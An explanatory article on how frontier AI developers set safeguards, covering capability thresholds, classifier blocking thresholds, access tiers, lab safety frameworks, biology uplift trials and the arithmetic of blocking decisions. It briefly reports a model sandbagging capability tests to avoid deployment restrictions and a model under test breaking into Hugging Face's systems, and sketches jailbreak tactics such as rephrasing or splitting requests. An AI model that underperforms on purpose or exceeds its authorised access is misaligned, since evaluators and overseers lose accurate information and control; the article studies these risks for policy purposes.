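# How AI developers decide what frontier models may answer and who may use them when risks are uncertain

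## What does a developer decide when it sets safeguards for a frontier model?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and people use them to write software, analyse data and work on scientific problems. Some of the same capabilities would also help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring and banning accounts, and restricting who gets access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

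Setting safeguards is harder because many of the abilities that could cause harm are dual-use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives examples from cybersecurity and biology, the two fields that worry developers most. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who must repair them and the people who want to exploit them. A model that assists with biology research could also help someone develop a harmful pathogen. If a developer trained such an ability away to prevent misuse, it would also lose the model's help with legitimate repairs or research.

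The danger of an alarming answer depends on uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with what that person could do without it. A closely related term, marginal risk, means the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools and models already allow. If a search engine would find the same instructions just as quickly, the model's answer adds almost no marginal risk.

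### Three decisions

A developer that sets safeguards makes three decisions, which are easy to confuse, partly because two of them involve something called a threshold.

In the capability decision, a company judges whether its model has reached a capability threshold, which is the level of a dangerous ability at which the company's published policy calls for stronger safeguards. The company usually decides this before release, based on expert opinion and tests that leave some uncertainty.

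A developer decides which requests to block. It runs classifiers, smaller automated systems that score requests or answers for risk, and chooses a blocking threshold, the score above which the system blocks. At any threshold, the classifier will make some false positives (benign requests that it blocks) and some false negatives (harmful requests that it lets through). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite.

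In the access decision, a developer chooses how much to permit different users. It can vet a hospital's security team or a vaccine laboratory and then block fewer of their requests than it would from the general public. Each level of permission is called an access tier.

OpenAI made all three decisions for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model of early 2026, and described them in *Cyber Safety*, a guide for software developers. As a precaution, it treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. It set automated monitors to detect suspicious activity and expected them to affect only a very small portion of traffic. It also opened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets users who verify their identity continue high-risk security work. OpenAI could have changed any one of these decisions without changing the other two. For example, it could have made the monitors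 far stricter, or kept them as they were and exempted nobody.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user pastes a few hundred lines of code into a coding tool and asks the model to find security flaws. The path described below for this request combines OpenAI's arrangements for GPT-5.3-Codex with the layers that Anthropic (2026) lists on the page recording changes to its safety policy. Anthropic drew up those layers in October 2024 as a non-binding plan, mainly to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No company necessarily uses this exact combination.

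The system identifies the account behind a request before the model processes it. Under Anthropic's plan, most accounts get the standard safeguards, but a partner can have them adjusted after a review of its trustworthiness and the benefits of its intended use. This user has an ordinary account. Someone at the company decided what an ordinary account may do and what evidence would justify an exception.

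As the next safeguard, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing credentials. A request to look for flaws isn't clearly malicious, so the model will probably start to answer. The people who wrote the training material decided what counts as clearly malicious. If they had defined it more broadly, the model would also refuse to help programmers check their own work.

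Training alone is a weak barrier, because users find jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A user might present an attack as a classroom exercise or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Developers therefore add classifiers that sit outside the model. An input classifier scores the risk of the request, and an output classifier scores the risk of the answer. In Anthropic's plan, the output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or fragment of a word) the model writes, so the system can step in before the answer is finished. In the classroom example, the score might stay low while the model describes a flaw and climb once it begins to write a working attack. The developer chooses which examples to train the classifier on and how high the score must be to block an answer.

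A developer can send a risky request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. OpenAI did this by routing high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber skills. The user still gets an answer, though it may miss subtler flaws. OpenAI also chose to show users the switch through request logs and a notice in its command-line tool. Without the notice, a programmer might mistake a poor answer for the best the newer model could do.

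Other checks run after the answer has gone out, and they can be slower and more thorough because no user is waiting for them. Anthropic's plan describes a cheap model that scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, with human reviewers for borderline cases. A request to find flaws in code may look innocent by itself but not as part of a series targeting unrelated companies. Staff decide what counts as suspicious and when a person should review it.

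Finally, a developer can restrict a user's account. OpenAI relied mostly on account-level checks for GPT-5.3-Codex, so a false positive could make a security researcher lose access to the model rather than a single answer. Affected users could regain access by joining Trusted Access. OpenAI also gave users a command for reporting mistakes and said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

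Developers use what they learn from all this to adjust the earlier steps. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, Anthropic plans to retrain its classifiers against it quickly. The company also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it has since built an automated system that searches for ways past its biological-weapons classifiers. The company says it compared the system's results with those of bounties it ran between April and September 2026, and it marked as complete its goal of at least matching the outside participants.

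Developers use so many layers of safeguards because each one sometimes fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the same principle across training, internal use and public release, and says the company wants to depend less on any single safeguard.

### The frameworks behind the decisions

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy that ties model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. METR, the research organisation that had introduced the idea that year, counted twelve in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The details differ considerably, but in most of them the company names a capability threshold, tests its models against it, and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches it. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, and all twelve contained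 deployment safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets a company prepare for a danger that does not exist yet without adding safeguards before they are needed. The Forum adds that once a model has crossed a capability threshold and the developer has added safeguards, the developer must still judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

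OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability. A model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help people with only a basic relevant background create known threats. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The "Critical" level covers qualitatively new dangers and requires safeguards during development as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at that level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

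Companies revise these documents often, so a claim about what a framework requires needs a date.

| Company | Framework | Areas it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
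| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, as METR listed it in December 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, introduced April 2026 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological threats; loss of control |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as METR listed it in December 2025 | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |

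Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaces the older Frontier AI Framework that METR compared, a change the company announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta sets the new framework's thresholds by starting from catastrophic outcomes and working back to the model. OpenAI's rewrite of its safety rules followed a July incident in which a model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under Californian and European rules, but says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

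Anthropic has moved furthest from the simple if-then form, though its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still names thresholds. For a model that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use known chemical or biological weapons, the company promises classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, exemptions for trusted users, and continual searches for jailbreaks. For the industry as a whole, however, it now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, and it no longer bases those recommendations on fixed safety levels. Its reason is that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will suffice. It acknowledges the drawback that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment.

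The first difference is the baseline against which companies measure uplift, the extra help a model gives. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons uses a world without generative AI as the baseline, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the standard steady, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Comparing a model with whatever is on the market today avoids that problem but can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each model adds only a little risk to the last while the total keeps growing.

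### Why each decision is a judgement

Engineers who assess a nuclear plant can use records of how often components fail. AI developers have no such records for catastrophic misuse, and the Frontier Model Forum says that their estimates are mostly qualitative and that the few numbers often come from expert opinion. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that it needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for automated AI research.

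Judgments about automated AI research, a risk outside misuse, show how far informed people can differ. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this finding on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

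People can also agree about a model's abilities but disagree about which safeguards it needs. After OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyber capability, outside safety experts claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Fortune reported the exchange in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

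Better facts would narrow these disputes, but developers would still have to decide how to weigh harms that fall on different people. A strict blocking threshold harms engineers whose security checks are handled by a weaker model, and customers whose software stays unrepaired for longer. This harm may be unusually large at present if, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues, defenders have a brief period in which AI can give them an advantage over attackers. A loose threshold harms the owners of systems that intruders break into, who may never have used the model. Even if a developer knows its safeguards' error rates, it must still judge how many engineers' work it is willing to interrupt to prevent one hospital from being locked out of its records.

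If a company declares a capability threshold met too early, every biologist or programmer who uses the model faces restrictions that add little safety. If it waits too long, the public is exposed to a risk it did not agree to. Cautious access rules burden people who cannot easily prove who they are or whom they work for, such as researchers without an institution. OpenAI acknowledges that Trusted Access may not suit everyone. But anyone a developer trusts by mistake gets a dangerous capability with fewer safeguards.

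Developers also have their own interest in these decisions, because excessive blocking drives customers away, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on others. The Frontier Model Forum writes that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires public discussion and a wide range of perspectives. For now the companies decide, and under OpenAI's framework an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership approves or rejects.

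## Why do capability tests not settle whether a model needs stronger safeguards?

The people who judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold rely mostly on test scores. But no company can directly test what the threshold describes, such as whether a person with an ordinary science degree could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Inferring this from test scores takes several steps, and developers have measurements for only some of them.

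### From a test score to an attack

The expected number of successful biological attacks is roughly the number of people who try, times the chance that each gets the materials, times the chance that someone with the materials can make the weapon work. That last chance depends on the person's knowledge and hands-on skill. A model could raise any of these numbers, but capability tests mostly measure knowledge.

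Even a model's knowledge is hard to measure, because different tests can lead to different conclusions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report published with the model on its tests, risks and safeguards, gives an example. ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user, scored higher than a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile on multiple-choice questions about obscure laboratory know-how. But it scored below the median PhD scientist on questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols.

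A person can also know every step of a laboratory procedure and still contaminate the cells. Testing this practical skill requires people to do the work in a laboratory, and AI companies had hardly begun such tests by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists only one trial with human participants. Anthropic ran that trial, and its participants wrote a plan but did no laboratory work.

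The biosecurity group SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent a computer task that stood in for acquiring a pathogen despite an established control. The model partly succeeded, but it is still unknown how often a real person would get the pathogen this way.

Capability tests don't measure how many people would attempt an attack, which matters as much as anything they do measure. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists that number among the company's uncertainties, along with how long an attacker would need access to the model. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 7%. With 20 attackers, the expected number of successes rises from 1 to 1.4, and with 2,000 it rises from 100 to 140. The model might also increase the number of attackers by encouraging people who would otherwise have thought the project hopeless.

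A cyberattack has fewer physical steps, since the attacker needs little more than a computer, but the tests tend to leave out the defenders. In OpenAI's Cyber Range test, a model tries to break into a simulated network from start to finish. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that these networks do not yet represent a well-defended target, where monitoring could detect the model and block it. They also lack the clutter of a real network, so the way in is easier to find.

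Test scores can understate or overstate a model's ability. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because better prompting or extra tools might bring out more ability than its testers found. A model with web access may score too high by looking up answers to questions meant to test its reasoning. A model may also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this in question-and-answer tests on subjects such as biology. In some cases the model's written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

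### Two precautions in biology

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that included classifiers against biological-weapons requests and stronger security against theft of the model. Its policy required ASL-3 once a model could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required these protections if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold. To release Opus 4 without them, Anthropic would therefore have had to show that the model was safe enough.

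Several results made that claim hard to defend. Anthropic found that Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic also ran the trial that the Future of Life Institute lists. Contractors in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

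According to *Claude 4*, a technical primer that summarises the results, the internet group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each give or take 13 points. That uplift of 2.53 times was below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set, but close enough that Anthropic would not rule out the danger. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, had an uplift of 1.70 times, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

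A ratio like this is an unreliable basis for a decision. With an internet score of 25%, reaching the threshold of 2.8 takes a score of 70%. The measured score of 63% has a margin of 13 points, so the true score could be above or below 70%. The ratio also depends heavily on the comparison group's score. If the internet group had scored 40%, no model could have reached 2.8 even with perfect plans, because 100% is only 2.5 times 40%.

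Other evidence suggested that stronger safeguards might not be needed. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted Anthropic's finding that both new models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". On short computational biology tasks, Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7. Ho and Berg, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had concluded from its tests that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Much of the answer is that Anthropic's rule requires stronger safeguards even when the results are mixed. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan similarly explained that the company was not certain that Opus 4 posed a severe risk, but had not ruled out that it could help a novice terrorist.

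OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent two months later. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that this one could. The test results were mixed. On ten questions that required heavy searching of the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, where OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. On virology troubleshooting it did no better than earlier models. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and rated its knowledge as close to their own. But they thought that inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills, and that the model's mistakes could delay even someone with some experience by months.

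OpenAI's argument for the High rating responded to what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep. OpenAI's previous models had come close to the threshold and each new one was a little better, so the company assessed the small improvements together. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, who conceded that the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but believed that releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

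Outsiders disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved for acting without definitive evidence. *Risky Business*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised the company for doing so. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, was more critical. It notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went from denying that their models had dangerous biological abilities to saying that they might, all within about three months, and argues that the companies had never shown the denials to be true. OpenAI's results give this argument some support, because o3, which the company had not rated High, did about as well as ChatGPT agent on the biology tasks where searching many sources didn't help much.

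### A trial in a real laboratory

How much these precautions achieved depends on how much the models help people with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to large language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Claude Opus 4 family, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025.

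Five tasks together imitated reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a modified laboratory virus and measure RNA. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants also had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

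The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completion of the three central tasks: the cells, the DNA and the virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Keeping cells alive, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Keeping cells alive, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
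| All three central tasks, from a statistical model of the pooled data | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, from the same model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Only nine of 153 people completed the central tasks, so the difference between the groups means very little. If one more person with a language model had finished, the two rates would have been almost identical. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would succeed without language models and 40.4% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if language models had doubled the odds of success.

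Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The estimated chance of any improvement was 85.5%. The researchers did this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but partial progress also suggested that language models helped. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks, a larger share of the language-model group got through. That group also took about six days less to succeed at keeping cells alive.

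This result can accurately be described as either "no proven uplift" or "uplift not excluded", because the interval includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling). The trial therefore did not supply the proof of danger that some people want before adding safeguards, or the proof of safety that others want before going without them. Reading the data more carefully will not settle which side should carry the burden of proof. The trial does make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 multiplied novices' success on such tasks by much more than 2.6 on average.

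The laboratory study by Hong and colleagues also gives a reason to distrust written tests as a guide to practical danger. In Anthropic's trial, participants who had to write a plan scored two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as without it. Hong and colleagues gave participants models from the same family, among others, and estimated only a 1.4-fold improvement in laboratory work. The two studies graded different things, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But both groups in the laboratory study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that people learned things from watching a procedure that they could not easily get from text.

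The trial is a poor guide to a complete attack, because Hong and colleagues did not test whether participants could obtain the materials or set up the laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. It is an even poorer guide to the models of 2026. Participants got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Language models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised systems make far fewer of these errors. Users may also become more skilled. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. For these reasons, the researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. But ordinary users get these models with the safeguards switched on, so they would probably get less help than the participants did.

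Six days after Hong and colleagues released their results, Anthropic said it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, which it did not name but which sounds like Hong and colleagues' trial. It said the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished. The company had once hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

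### Two precautions in cybersecurity

OpenAI had faced the same difficulty earlier that month with GPT-5.3-Codex. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required the same three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set pass marks, which it called "canary thresholds".

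OpenAI considers excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. The company can rule out High capability if a model fails any of them. It can no longer do that once a model passes all three, though the model may still fall short in the real world. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, and OpenAI treated it as High while saying that it could not be certain the model had reached that level.

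GPT-5.3-Codex clearly outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on only one of three tests. It solved 80% of the scenarios in Cyber Range and the old model solved 53%, although a single success in 16 attempts counted as a solution. The two models did equally well on capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the player has to find a hidden string. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure how consistently a model can attack flaws in web applications, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI had ruled out the old model for lack of consistency, but it ran only 34 of these challenges, so the gap between the models is about one challenge. Irregular, an outside security lab, also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges.

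OpenAI initially had the same kind of doubt about Astra, but resolved it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many hardened critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, and a hardened system has strong defences. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

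OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical threshold, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused internal work on it that did not meet the new standard. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that it did.

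By then OpenAI had better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have been trained on the test material, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control of the system.

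This evidence matches the threshold much more closely than a benchmark score does, because the threshold describes attacks that work on real software. Nobody can run the equivalent test in biology, because a full demonstration would mean making a weapon. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, since the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems and the company's announcement describes one browser and one operating system. The tests also could not measure how many people would try to misuse Astra, or how well its safeguards would stop them.

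### When no model can be ruled out

In each of these cases the developer followed roughly the same rule, which was to treat a danger as real if it could not rule it out. One reason is that evidence arrives late. Participants in the laboratory trial finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. A company that waited for proof would have left the model without the extra protections for those nine months and would still not have had proof at the end.

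Requiring stronger safeguards until a model is shown to be safe also removes a reason to test badly. If a company needs them only once tests prove danger, it can test half-heartedly, find little and carry on as before. Under a rule that requires proof of safety, the same poor testing leaves the company with the stricter safeguards. Acting early also gives a developer time to practise. Anthropic expected the first version of its ASL-3 safeguards to have faults and wanted to find them before it needed the protections.

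A rule that flags every model the tests don't clear stops being informative when the tests no longer clear any. Suppose 20 out of 100 models are dangerous. If the tests clear 50 of the harmless ones, the rule flags the other 50, and 40% of those are dangerous, twice the rate among all models. If the tests clear none, the rule flags all 100, and only 20% of those are dangerous, so a flag gives the company no information about whether a model is dangerous.

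In biology, developers are close to the point where tests no longer show which models need stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic could still tell Opus 4 apart from Sonnet 4, but by the following February its models were passing most of its quick tests. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High for biology in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent. It then gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same rating as the rest of the GPT-5 series, although that model still scored below the median expert on repairing laboratory protocols. A similar change has happened in cybersecurity at the High level. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI wrote that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'". According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it first extended its High-level cyber protections to a general-purpose model in March 2026.

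Once every new model is rated High, the developer is in effect requiring strong safeguards for all frontier models. That may well be sensible, but the developer has to justify it separately, because the tests no longer distinguish the models that need protection from those that don't. The rating is also too coarse to show how much protection a model needs. ChatGPT agent often had trouble carrying out tasks, as opposed to answering questions, but a later model that could guide a novice through the whole process might get the same High rating.

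Developers can partly restore the rule's ability to distinguish between models by raising the threshold and using harder tests. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, as High and not Critical, so the Critical threshold still separated the two. But after Astra's perfect score, the original ExploitBench could not show whether another model was stronger. OpenAI could replace that test with 20 recently published flaws, but replacing the laboratory trial would take another laboratory and months of people's time.

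How strict the rule is also depends on who decides what counts as ruled out. Anthropic judged an uplift of 2.53 too close to its threshold of 2.8, but an uplift of 1.70 well short of it. Careful people could disagree about results in the wide range between those two figures. It is also easier to add precautionary safeguards than to remove them. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. To conclude that, it would need the evidence it lacked when it added the protections, and even eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 people could not rule out a doubling of novices' success.

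## How is the line between answered and blocked requests drawn?

After deciding that a model needs strong safeguards, a developer must still choose which requests to block. The model should explain how viruses copy themselves but not how to release one in an airport. Other questions fall between these two, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask them in the same words. The developer has to set a rule for those questions without knowing who is asking.

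### A rule for a single request

Decision theory gives a simple rule for this choice. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the system can see. Let L be the loss if the model answers a harmful request, and B the loss if the system blocks a benign one. If the model answers, the expected loss is p × L. If the system blocks, the expected loss is (1 − p) × B. The developer should block when answering has the higher expected loss:

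p × L > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B/(B + L).

The right-hand side is the blocking threshold. If L and B were equal, the developer would block any request that was more likely harmful than not. But L is usually much larger than B, which makes the threshold very low. If L is 10,000 times B, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Raising the estimate of L to 1,000,000 times B lowers the threshold about a hundredfold, to about 0.0001%.

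People can easily have very different estimates of L, the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that a single answer causes it. Suppose a block costs a benign user $1 and a successful attack would cost $10 billion. If answering a harmful request raises the chance of an attack by one in a million, L is $10,000. If it raises that chance by one in 10,000, L is $1 million. Nobody has measured the increase, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle how much models help novices. Where the line falls can therefore depend more on a disputed guess about a rare disaster than on anything in the request itself.

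Benign users lose less from a blocked request when a less capable model answers it instead. If they get 80% of the value from the weaker model's answer, B falls by 80% and the threshold for blocking falls by about as much. A developer with a good fallback should therefore block more requests than one that can only refuse.

Counting only marginal risk raises the threshold instead. If an attacker could get nine-tenths of the same help elsewhere, L falls to a tenth of its value and the threshold rises about tenfold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) applies similar reasoning to jailbreaks. It proposes to score each one partly by "capability gain", which is low if existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do what the jailbreak unlocks. The fallback model is one of those tools, so if it would also help an attacker, blocking the stronger model prevents only the extra help that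 model would have given. But a developer that relies on this argument for every new model can end up with the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

### Ten million requests

A developer does not know p for each request, but it can measure roughly how many mistakes its classifier makes at each blocking threshold. The example below uses invented numbers.

Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 10 are harmful. At a looser setting, the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of benign ones, so on average it stops 9.5 harmful requests and blocks about 50,000 benign ones. At a stricter setting, it catches 99% and blocks 5%, so it stops 9.9 harmful requests and blocks about 500,000 benign ones. The stricter setting stops 0.4 more harmful requests and blocks about 450,000 more benign ones, which is about 1.1 million more benign requests blocked for each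 additional harmful request stopped.

The table gives the total expected loss for three estimates of L, counted in benign blocks.

| Setting | Harmful requests answered | Benign requests blocked | Total loss if L = 10,000 B | Total loss if L = 1 million B | Total loss if L = 10 million B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 10 | 0 | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 million |
| Looser classifier | 0.5 | about 50,000 | 55,000 | 550,000 | 5.05 million |
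| Stricter classifier | 0.1 | about 500,000 | 501,000 | 600,000 | 1.5 million |
| Block everything | 0 | about 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The looser setting is much better if L is 10,000 times B, and slightly better if L is a million times B. The stricter setting is better only when L is more than about 1.1 million times B. If fallback reduces B to a fifth of its original value, the stricter setting is better once L exceeds about 225,000 times the original B.

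If a developer estimates that L is a million times B, answering everything and blocking everything are equally bad, so without a classifier the developer would have no reason to prefer releasing the model to keeping it switched off. With either classifier setting, the loss is less than a tenth of what it would be from answering or blocking everything.

Even at the looser setting, only about one blocked request in 5,300 is harmful, because harmful requests are so rare. The developer doesn't know how rare they are. If 100 of the 10 million requests were harmful instead of 10, the stricter setting would block about 110,000 more benign requests for each additional harmful request it stopped, a tenth of the previous figure.

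### When an attacker can try again

A classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests may still fail against an attacker who keeps rephrasing a blocked request. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With a 1% miss rate, it is 18%.

Monitoring and bans help by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer closed the account after three blocked requests, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 64% to 14%. But that rule would also ban innocent people. A biologist who sent 1,000 benign requests would be blocked about five times at the looser setting, so someone needs to review the person's requests before closing the account. A determined attacker can also open new accounts.

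Treating the attempts as independent is only a simplification. A classifier that reliably recognises a topic may block all 20 versions of a request, while an attacker who learns from each block may have a better chance with each new attempt.

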